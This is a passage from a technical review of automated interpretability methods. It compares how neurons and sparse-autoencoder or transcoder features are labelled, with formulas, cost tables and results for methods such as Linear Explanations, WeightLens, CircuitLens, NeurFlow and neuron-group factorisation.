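P(dog | x) is the probability that the image contains a dog. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase fits an image. If an image has a 0.9 probability of containing a dog and 0.1 of containing a cat, the prediction is 2.9. To find the concepts, Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on images from the whole activation range. They then add one concept at a time, up to ten, and stop when the next one would raise the correlation by less than 0.02.

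One ResNet-50 neuron fires most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sledges, and more weakly on dog-like animals. Methods that use only the top images miss the animals. Across the same layer, the weighted labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. The weighted labels' ablation score was only 0.07 out of 1, but this was more than three times that of any earlier method.

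Much of the gain seems to come from using the whole range of activations, since even single-concept labels did well. Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers which images contained the concept in each label, then correlated the ratings with the neuron's activations. Across 100 neurons from each of two models, single-concept Linear Explanations averaged a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for MAIA. SigLIP had helped to produce the Linear Explanations labels and also contributed to the scoring, but these labels still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP. The researchers suggest that MAIA's focus on high activations made its labels too specific, and that their quality varied between neurons. MAIA ran on GPT-4o in this study, so with a newer model it might score closer to Linear Explanations. MAIA might also do better on sparse autoencoder features, which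 usually have fewer meanings.

### Adding what the unit promotes

All these methods label what activates a unit, so more rounds of the same tests won't reveal how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and, when active, promotes words about war. A reader who knows both facts can see that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

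They use two ways to find the promoted words. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. This method needs one multiplication and no input text, but it misses any effect that passes through later layers. The second method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high activation on 32 short prompts and measures how the logits change. It includes the effects of later layers, but a feature may behave differently at such a high activation than in normal use. For both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

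Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a label describes a feature's effect on the output. They had the model write one set of texts with that feature amplified and one set for each of two other features, and a judge chose the set that matched the label. For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange, where guessing would give 33%. The order reversed when they tested whether sentences written from the label activated the unit more than unrelated sentences did. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the activation-based labels passed, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange.

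Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The explainer's prompt can include both the activating texts and the promoted tokens, so adding the output effect doesn't require several rounds.

### The cost of extra rounds

| Method | Work or cost for one neuron or feature |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's single pass | One call to write the label, 0.016 cents with GPT-4o mini |
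| Choi and colleagues | 50 candidate labels and their scores, 4.6 cents |
| Output-centric labels | One call, plus one matrix multiplication or a few short runs of the model |
| Linear Explanations | No calls to a language model, about four seconds on one graphics processor |
| NeuronScope | Up to 40 candidate labels per meaning, or about 200 for a typical Llama neuron |
| SAGE | At least ten calls, at about 26,500 tokens per turn |
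| MAIA | 65 cents or $1.16, depending on the image model |

The estimate of ten calls for SAGE includes one to write the hypotheses, two to test each hypothesis once, and one for the review. The "can't" feature had at least ten tests, which would take more than 20 calls. Starting with more hypotheses requires more calls and seems to help little. When Han and colleagues raised the number from five to 15, predictive accuracy rose from 0.648 to 0.667.

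At 65 cents per neuron, labelling as many neurons as Choi and colleagues did would cost about $300,000, compared with their $21,000. Parallel computing can shorten the wait but can't reduce the cost. It therefore makes more sense to label every neuron in a single pass and save the extra rounds for those that matter to a particular question.

### Interactions that testing one unit can't reveal

More rounds can reduce the number of shared labels, since a narrower label such as "can't" distinguishes a feature from its neighbours better than "negative contractions" does. But if two features fire on the same inputs, SAGE will probably give them much the same label without recording that they share a role. It could check for this by recording which other features fire on each test text, which would take little extra work and still let it label each feature independently.

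Compensation is harder to detect. Oikarinen and Weng remove one neuron at a time, so two neurons that do the same job could both appear unimportant in their measurements, even if removing both would do serious damage. Amplifying a neuron, as TokenChange does, can reveal its effect despite the duplicate, but doesn't reveal that a duplicate exists.

Working out how far neurons cancel each other requires numbers as well as verbal labels. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 3 and adds 0.5 to the logit of "war" per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 2 and subtracts 0.6 per unit. Together they add 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Weighted labels such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" could in principle supply the activations for this sum, and VocabProj could supply the effects per unit. But the predictions would have to be far more accurate than they are now, because if the first neuron's predicted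 activation were 20% too low, the net effect would appear to be zero.

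## Passing labels from layer to layer: WeightLens and CircuitLens

WeightLens and CircuitLens, the two methods from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, both use the connections between transcoder features as evidence. Only WeightLens passes labels from one layer to the next.

### A fixed connection and a changing activation

Both methods start from the formula for one transcoder feature's direct influence on a later one, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived. For an earlier feature A and a later feature B, it is

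contribution = a × (d · e)

Here a is A's activation, d is A's decoder direction, and e is B's encoder vector (the direction B responds to). Only a depends on the text.

Suppose that d = (2, 1, 0) and e = (0.5, −0.4, 1). The connection is then

d · e = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) + 0 × 1 = 0.6

In a text where A has an activation of 5, it contributes 3 to B. B fires if the sum of all the contributions it receives, plus a fixed bias, exceeds zero. With a bias of −2, A's contribution alone is enough, and B's activation is 1. But if a third feature contributes −1.6 in another text, the total is −0.6 and B stays at zero, even though A's activation and its connection to B are unchanged.

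Fixed connections allow more general conclusions than an experiment on one sentence. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, such an experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same in another sentence. The fixed connections give some indication of whether they would. Sparse autoencoder features on either side of a feedforward layer have no equivalent fixed connection, because one affects the other through the layer's neurons, whose response changes with the text.

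The same calculation works for tokens if d is replaced with the token's embedding (the numbers that represent it at the model's input). Dunefsky and colleagues used this to rank GPT-2 Small's whole vocabulary for a feature in the first layer. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature fires on surnames, mainly Polish ones.

### From weights to a label

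WeightLens begins with this ranking. For GPT-2, a token becomes a candidate for the label if its score is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold is 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. WeightLens also uses much the same calculation as VocabProj to find the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, and can add them to the label.

Next, WeightLens calculates the feature's connections to features in every earlier layer. Where a connection is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, the later feature inherits the earlier feature's tokens as candidates. WeightLens then runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. Finally, it merges different forms of the same word. The label is a list of tokens, so the method needs neither a dataset nor an explainer.

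For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B fires on forms of the word "all". Its top tokens in the first step are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens include "all", "All" and "ALL", and it can inherit those tokens. The connection matters in real text too. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, nearly as much as the embedding of "all" (8.91).

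This labelling is strictly sequential, because the layer-20 feature can't inherit "all" until the layer-18 feature has a label. Only the token lists depend on earlier labels, so the connections can be calculated for the whole model at once.

### How mistakes and omissions spread

The threshold for inheriting tokens is fairly low. If the connections followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so a feature would have around 22 chance connections to each earlier layer, or about 440 in total for a feature in layer 20. The threshold for tokens themselves is much stricter, and about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would pass it by chance.

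WeightLens therefore relies heavily on the check in the forward pass. One feature in layer 21 fires on insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, but its strongest connections include a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The check removes inherited tokens that don't activate the insect feature. It also limits the spread of mistakes, because WeightLens tests a wrong token from an early label again on each later feature that inherits it, and keeps the token only if it activates that feature too. An explainer that wrote new labels from earlier ones without such a test could repeat a mistake through all the later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that without the check, noise would build up from layer to layer and quickly make the labels worse.

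Omissions spread more easily. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma fires on Python code for drawing plots and is strongly connected to a layer-2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature on its own, so the check rejects both. The token "receptor" passes, and the feature often fires on it in real text. The label is therefore correct but leaves out the plotting code. A later feature can then inherit "receptor" from layer 3 but not "plots", although it may still get "plots" directly from layer 2. If the check rejects every candidate, as it does for about two thirds of Gemma's features, the feature has no tokens to pass on.

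### Large connections that do nothing useful

WeightLens assumes that an unusually strong connection is meaningful. Superposition gives good reason to doubt this, because it makes the directions of features overlap, which creates connections that the model has no use for. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one of their small artificial models, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. They describe their results as very preliminary.

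Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer model trained on real text. They measured how much each connection changes the model's output, and whether removing it improves or worsens the predictions. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only harm the predictions. Across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size.

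The check in WeightLens wouldn't catch a case like "utions", because it tests only the tokens that activate a feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate the promoted tokens, and treat them as optional.

Another feature in the one-layer model shows that the right label can be hard to find from the weights. The feature fires on newlines in repetitive code, but its connection from the newline token is only weakly positive, and its strongest token connections are negative ones from other kinds of whitespace. Attention to the surrounding code makes it fire, while the negative connections stop it from firing on spaces. WeightLens would probably never consider the newline as a candidate. If it did, a newline with no code before it would probably fail the check.

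Strong connections aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text in the same model had sensible tokens at the top of its list. The model has only 2.9 million parameters, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is in Gemma, although "Penh" and "Gaulle" look like examples of it. Turner and colleagues got better results by ranking connections by their effect on the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the model's loss by only about 0.01, far less than removing the smallest 70% did. But measuring the effects took about 537 million tokens of text, and WeightLens is attractive partly because it needs no dataset.

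Testing promoted tokens on a sample of features takes less compute. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also analyse features from their weights alone, but independently, inheriting nothing from other features. They looked for features whose top tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They took 100 of these features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, set each to zero on a text that strongly activated it, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a comparison feature without a coherent group of tokens. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. So promoted tokens often describe a real effect, at least when they form a coherent group.

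About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models met Liu and Deng's criteria. That share depends on their thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers was more robust, with fewer of these features in the middle layers of the Gemma models than in the early or late ones.

### Tracing activations in CircuitLens

CircuitLens is meant for features that depend on context. It takes 100 texts from across a feature's activation range, with extra weight on the rare strong activations, and traces each activation back through the attention heads. For an earlier token and one head, the contribution is

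contribution = attention × (v · e)

Here "attention" is how strongly the head attends from the current token to the earlier one, v is what the head would copy from the earlier token, and e is again the feature's encoder vector. If the attention is 0.6 and v · e is 5, the earlier token contributes 3. CircuitLens keeps the token on which the feature fires and the tokens with unusually large contributions, and masks the rest.

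One feature in layer 12 of Gemma fires on various words with no obvious connection. After CircuitLens masked the irrelevant text, the remaining tokens showed that the feature fires on things already mentioned or identified by words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". An explainer given the full texts would have had to find this pattern itself.

CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on the text the model generates next. For example, a feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

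A feature may fire for several reasons, so CircuitLens also groups the texts by cause. For each text, it lists the earlier features and the attention heads that contributed most, then compares the lists using Jaccard similarity. If one text has contributors {feature 12, feature 80, head 3} and another has {feature 12, feature 80, head 7}, they share two of four distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups similar texts. The explainer labels each cluster, then combines the labels into one for the feature.

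Features in layer 0 had 1.05 clusters on average, compared with 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The number of clusters isn't a reliable count of a feature's meanings. For one feature that fires on colour words, CircuitLens separated white clothes from green or black containers and treated white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. With a looser setting, it put all these examples in one cluster, which gives a clearer description of the feature.

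The clustering uses features 12 and 80 only as identifiers, so it doesn't need their labels. CircuitLens labels features independently unless researchers add the tokens from WeightLens, which may come from earlier labels.

Tracing on one A100 GPU takes about five hours for a single pass to record the activations, plus another eight hours for every 1,000 features analysed. At that rate, analysing all of the roughly 426,000 transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take about 3,400 GPU hours. Tracing effects on the next 15 generated tokens would raise this to about 8,500.

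### Results on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Coverage fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama but not in those of GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this may be due to how Gemma and Llama encode token positions. In later layers of Gemma, some features link a token to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

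They measured the quality of the labels on Gemma, with a language model as judge, using four scores:

- Clarity is high if texts written from the label activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary texts.
- Responsiveness is high if the feature activates more on existing texts that fit the label than on random ones.
- Purity is high if the feature activates only on texts that fit the label.
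- Faithfulness measures whether amplifying or removing the feature changes how often the labelled concept appears in the model's output.

The baselines were Neuronpedia's labels and MaxAct*, an existing method whose explainer receives 15 texts drawn from the 1,000 with the highest activations. The figures below are averages over ten layers, with about 250 features per layer.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
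|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

WeightLens does best on clarity, where it has an advantage because it has already checked that its tokens activate the feature. Its lower purity suggests that many labels are too narrow, like "receptor" for the feature that also fires on plotting code. Adding the promoted tokens reduced clarity to 0.56. The comparison covers only features that WeightLens could label. The Neuronpedia labels were also worse for the other features, so the ones compared are easier in general. Golimblevskaia and colleagues didn't test a version without inheritance, so the scores don't show how much passing labels from layer to layer improves them.

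The comparison for CircuitLens evidently includes some different features, which is why the baselines have different scores.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens of text | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same, with WeightLens tokens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
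| MaxAct*, 2.3 billion tokens of text | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The fairest comparison is between MaxAct* and the version of CircuitLens that used the same 2.3 billion tokens. CircuitLens has much higher clarity, slightly higher responsiveness and about the same purity. With the smaller dataset, it matches MaxAct* on clarity but scores considerably lower on the other two. Adding WeightLens tokens makes up part of the difference. The larger dataset may not fully explain the better results, because Golimblevskaia and colleagues also switched from sampling the whole activation range to sampling the top of it.

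Average faithfulness was no higher than about 0.04 for any method, including the baselines. Tracing a feature's effects therefore didn't produce labels that predicted the effect of changing that feature. The researchers attribute the low scores mainly to redundancy, since other features can have much the same effect. They suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

### Features that belong to the transcoder

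Both methods describe the transcoder's features and connections, which may not match those of the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and found that many features in late layers are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies often account for about half or more of all feature activations in those layers.

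Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 32,000 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found that about 94% of the neuron copies reappeared in a second training run, but only about 9% of the other features did. The other features also poorly reproduced how the original layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Labels that WeightLens traces through these features may therefore depend on connections that another transcoder for the same model would not contain.

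This is a particular concern for sequential labelling, because neuron copies are rare in the early layers, where inheritance begins. But a label can still accurately describe when an unstable feature fires. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled two-word phrases and, for 76% of them, found a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on that phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. A label for such a feature could be correct about the phrase but give little information about how the original layer processes it.

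Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the original model. Each strongly active neuron in these models has an approximate input direction and a fixed output direction, so researchers could estimate connections between neurons in much the same way. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest using gradient-based attribution to extend CircuitLens beyond transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski have already used that kind of attribution on the neurons of Gemma 3 27B to trace a circuit containing neurons related to apology and distress.

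## Finding groups of neurons before naming them

A network can spread one concept over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many concepts. In both cases, a group of neurons may be easier to label than its members. If several neurons have the same function, one label can cover them all. If neuron 1 fires on bees and pink flowers, and neuron 2 fires on bees and taxis, neither has a single meaning, but an image that activates both probably contains a bee. Grouping might also improve the low faithfulness scores of WeightLens and CircuitLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute mainly to redundancy.

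### Sharing credit between redundant neurons

Redundant neurons are hard to detect one at a time. Suppose neurons A and B both fire on "Dallas", and the logit of "Austin" rises by 1 if at least one of them is intact.

| Neurons in place | Rise in the logit of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |

Ablating either neuron alone has an effect of 0, although together they are responsible for the whole rise.

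The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total differently. It adds the neurons in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when its turn comes. If A comes first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 0. If B comes first, it is the other way round. Each neuron gets 0.5, and the two values add up to 1. For neuron i in a set of n neurons, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

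The sum is over every set S of the other neurons, and v(S) is the output with only S in place. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i. For the pair that cancelled, the formula gives 2 and −2, the same values as attribution.

A value of 0.5 doesn't prove that a neuron is redundant. Two neurons that each added 0.5 regardless of the other would also get 0.5 each, but removing one of them would lower the logit. To tell the two cases apart, researchers still have to remove the neurons separately and together.

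An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, and n neurons have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty neurons have about a million sets, and the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit have about 2 × 10⁷⁷. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the neurons. With 1,000 orders, the Dallas circuit would need about 257,000 runs of the model, and the estimates for A and B would typically be off by about 0.016.

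### Neurons for a hierarchy of concepts

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) used a score based on the Shapley value, estimated by sampling, to find the neurons in an image classifier that contribute to a concept, either alone or in combination. The concepts form a hierarchy taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which runs from "husky" up through "canine" and "mammal" to "animal". The classifier had learned only from labels at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as "husky".

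HINT uses gradients to find the parts of a layer's activations that matter most for a concept, then trains a small linear classifier to separate them from other concepts and the background. To score a neuron, it keeps a random set of other neurons unchanged, randomises the rest, and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes when the neuron joins the set. A neuron that helps only in combination with others can therefore get a high score. But the score reflects only the size of the change, so a neuron that lowers the classifier's confidence in "bird" can score as highly as one that raises it.

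In a late layer of the classifier VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", none of which was a training label. Neuron 199 contributed to "mammal", "bird" and "car", and the linear classifier for birds also responded to car wheels.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores by training linear classifiers on only the top-scoring neurons and using them to locate objects in images. The top 20 neurons worked better than 20 random ones, and better than the 20 with the largest weights in the linear classifier, a method that treats neurons as independent. The best number of neurons depended on the network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classifiers using 10% of a VGG-16 layer located the object in 64.7% of images, compared with 62.6% for those using 80%. In ResNet-50, the same increase in neurons raised accuracy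 from 59.7% to 70.7%, so information about objects seems to be spread over more of its neurons.

HINT starts from names and looks for neurons to match them, so it can't find a concept that is missing from the hierarchy or narrower than the training classes. Its scores also don't determine where a group ends, and Wang and colleagues simply take the top 10 or 20 neurons.

### From core neurons to named groups

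In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) find groups of neurons first and name them last. They analyse one class of an image classifier at a time. For the class "bee", they take the images that the network classifies as bees and cut them into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes. They define a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most.

Next, they look for the neurons in the previous layer that determine this concept, which they call core concept neurons. If Vₐ is the set of top patches for neuron a, and Vₐ(without S) is the set after removing a group S from the previous layer, the core neurons are

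the group S, of at most τ neurons, with the smallest overlap between Vₐ(without S) and Vₐ

If only ten of the original 50 patches remain in the top 50 after the removal, the overlap is 0.2. This definition depends on the ranking of the patches, not the size of the activations. If removing a group halved every activation, the top 50 would stay the same and the group would appear unimportant.

Testing every group is impossible, since a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 6 × 10³⁴ groups of 16. NeurFlow instead scores each neuron separately with integrated gradients and takes those with the largest scores, positive or negative:

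importance = activation × average gradient as the activation rises from 0 to its actual value

Averaging the gradient helps when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the target is min(x, 1), where x is the neuron's activation, and x is 5. The gradient at 5 is zero, so activation times gradient gives 0. The average gradient between 0 and 5 is 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 gives the correct total of 1.

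This shortcut can miss redundant neurons, depending on how it is applied. For the pair above, with a target of min(A + B, 1), raising both activations from 0 together gives each neuron a score of 0.5, its Shapley value, but raising A while B stays at 1 gives A a score of 0. Standard integrated gradients raises all the inputs together, but the formula in *NeurFlow* can be read either way.

Starting from the output neuron for "bee", NeurFlow selects 16 core neurons in the layer below, then up to 16 for each of those, and continues down the network. It then forms and names the groups:

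1. It clusters each neuron's 50 patches by how they activate the previous layer. A polysemantic neuron might have one cluster of bees and another of pink petals.
2. For each cluster, it divides each core neuron's importance by the sum of the absolute importances. Scores of 6, 3 and −1 become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.
3. It compares the clusters of different neurons in the same layer. Neurons with similar clusters join the same group, and one neuron can belong to several groups.
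4. It adds up the weights between the members of two groups to get the strength of the connection between the groups.
5. GPT-4o receives the patches for a group and writes a label for it.

NeurFlow chooses the number of clusters in step 1 with an automatic criterion, but the minimum is two, so even a neuron with one clear meaning gets split. Step 3 groups neurons by what activates them, so two neurons that fire on the same patches but have opposite effects can end up in one group. Their weights will then cancel when NeurFlow adds them in step 4.

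NeurFlow is a joint method because it writes one label per group. GPT-4o can also receive the image patches for a group together with those for the groups that feed into it, and describe how the simpler features combine. Because GPT-4o works from these images rather than from finished labels, the labels don't have to be written in layer order.

### How well NeurFlow's choices hold up

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. For each of 50 target neurons, they compared the core neurons with 100 random groups, using groups of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. In every layer tested, the core neurons changed the target's concept more on average than the random groups did. The few random groups that changed it more did so by a negligible margin.

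In another test, they masked neurons and measured the network's accuracy on 50 classes. Masking the core neurons in layer 5a of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, whereas masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. When they masked everything except the core neurons, the results were unstable with four or eight core neurons per target, but the loss of accuracy was negligible with 20 or 24.

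Random neurons are a weak baseline because many of them may be unrelated to bees. The table compares NeurFlow with other methods and settings.

| Measure | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overlap compared with choosing neurons by their largest weights (negative is better) | −0.082 | −0.013 |
| Agreement (F1) with NeuronMCT, which looks for neurons that matter to the final output | 0.72 | 0.79 |
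| Agreement (F1) with NeuCEPT, another method with that aim | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Core neurons that stayed the same, out of 16, when the number of top patches varied from 30 to 190 (lowest average) | 14.0 | 14.9 |

An improvement of 0.082 means that about four more of the 50 patches dropped out of the top 50, and 0.013 means less than one more. The gain over reading the weights is therefore modest in ResNet50 and tiny in GoogLeNet.

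The importance scores predicted the effect of removing a single neuron fairly well, with an average correlation above 0.6 in every layer. For larger groups, Cao and colleagues added up the members' scores, and the correlation fell as the groups grew. One possible reason is that neurons' effects don't always add up, as with the redundant pair.

Most of these tests evaluate the choice of neurons rather than the groups or their names. The best evidence for the groups comes from images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees. NeurFlow found groups for pink petals and green backgrounds that were highly active on most of these images. Masking either group changed the prediction, while masking random neurons made almost no difference. Masking a group also lowered the "bee" logit most on images that contained that group's feature. The names have less support, since Cao and colleagues illustrate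 them with the class "great white shark" but do not score their accuracy.

### Factorising a layer's activations

NeurFlow needs a class to start from, which a language model doesn't have. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find groups from a collection of text instead. They record the activations of every neuron in one MLP layer and put them in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

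A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, with a positive or negative weight for each neuron. Each column of Y lists how strongly each group is present on one token. The values in Y can't be negative, so the reconstruction can add a group but never subtract one. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

For example, take three neurons and two groups with weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). If a token has 3 of one group and 1 of the other, the predicted activations are

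3 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (6, 4, −1)

The middle neuron belongs to both groups, so its activation of 4 is ambiguous on its own, but the other two neurons show how much of it comes from each group. An algorithm alternates between updating Z and Y to reduce the error and keeps only the largest weights in each group so that the groups stay small.

The method finds the groups jointly, as a sparse autoencoder does with its features. GPT-4o mini then labels each group independently, using the tokens with the highest values in Y or, in later layers, the tokens that the group promotes and suppresses. Unlike most sparse autoencoder features, each group is made directly from the model's neurons.

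Shafran and colleagues compared 100 groups of neurons per layer with features from large public autoencoders and from small autoencoders trained on the same text. To test detection, they wrote five sentences that fit each label and five neutral ones, then compared how closely the activations on each set matched the group. For more than 75% of the groups, the sentences that fit the label produced the closer match. The groups did about as well as the public autoencoders or better, and they beat the small ones.

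Shafran and colleagues tested causal effects by amplifying each group while the model continued the phrase "I think that". A judge rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the labelled concept. The groups did better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a method that derives a direction from sentences with and without a known concept. The scores were still low in Llama 3.1 8B, where the combined score for concept and fluency averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer, even though the researchers kept the best result from several strengths and both signs. A hundred groups may also represent broader concepts than a random sample from a large autoencoder, and broad concepts may be easier to express in a short text.

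Their most interesting result is about overlapping groups of neurons for the days of the week. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the neurons that all seven groups shared, and separately the neurons that belonged to only one group. The table shows how the logits of four days changed.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the Monday group | 2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
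| Only in the Thursday group | −0.9 | 4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Only in the Saturday group | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Shared by all seven groups | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons promote days in general, and the others select a particular day, mostly by promoting it and suppressing the rest. An explainer that labelled each neuron from its activations alone might accurately label a shared neuron "days of the week" and one of the others "Monday", but a reader wouldn't learn that the model combines these neurons to produce "Monday".

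### What happens when a component is removed

Some redundancy appears only when one part of a network is disabled and other parts compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 10 would lower the logit by only about 3.

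Self-repair also makes labelling harder. McGrath and colleagues warn that the MLP layers that lower the top token may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model's logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than its logit for "John". Three attention heads help write the name, but removing all three changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

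Their method for finding backups compares the effect of removing a component before and after the main heads are gone:

growth = effect of removal without the main heads − effect of removal with them

In the redundant pair, removing B has no effect while A is present but an effect of 1 after A is removed, so B's growth is 1. An irrelevant neuron has a growth of 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Labels based only on those measurements could not distinguish the two.

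The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The higher-scoring method needs two extra runs per candidate for each prompt, but someone has to choose the main components first. The experiments were on attention heads, so they don't show how common dormant backups are among neurons.

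Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something is missing. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They then varied the signal λ from these core neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. For another unit, they fitted a straight line:

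contribution = own + γλ

A unit with own = 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 normally and 0 when the signal is removed. Its contribution rises by 2 because it no longer counts against the answer, not because it follows a new rule and has started to support the answer. Of 81 units, most of them chosen because they were connected to words about truth, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate signal strengths fairly well.

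This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these units, but it covers only two tasks, and the rule breaks down outside the normal range of signals. Single ablations are still unreliable, because they underestimate the removed component's importance under either explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response in Pythia 410M, where the backup heads contributed more as the researchers removed ten other heads one at a time. But cutting only the direct connections to those backups did not produce the same response. Methods that use direct connections between weights, such as WeightLens, may therefore miss some of these relationships.

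### Choices that shape the groups

Grouping neurons requires choices that labelling them independently does not. NeurFlow analyses one class at a time, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 analyses, and the same neuron could be grouped and labelled differently in each. Matrix factorisation requires choosing a collection of text, and a concept that rarely appears there is unlikely to get its own group. The method for finding backups requires choosing a task and a set of components to remove.

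The number of groups also changes what they mean. When Shafran and colleagues factorised their groups again into fewer, larger ones, groups for individual days merged into "weekend" and then into "day of the week". No level is correct for every purpose. Three methods of setting the starting values for the factorisation gave similar average scores, but they may have found different groups.

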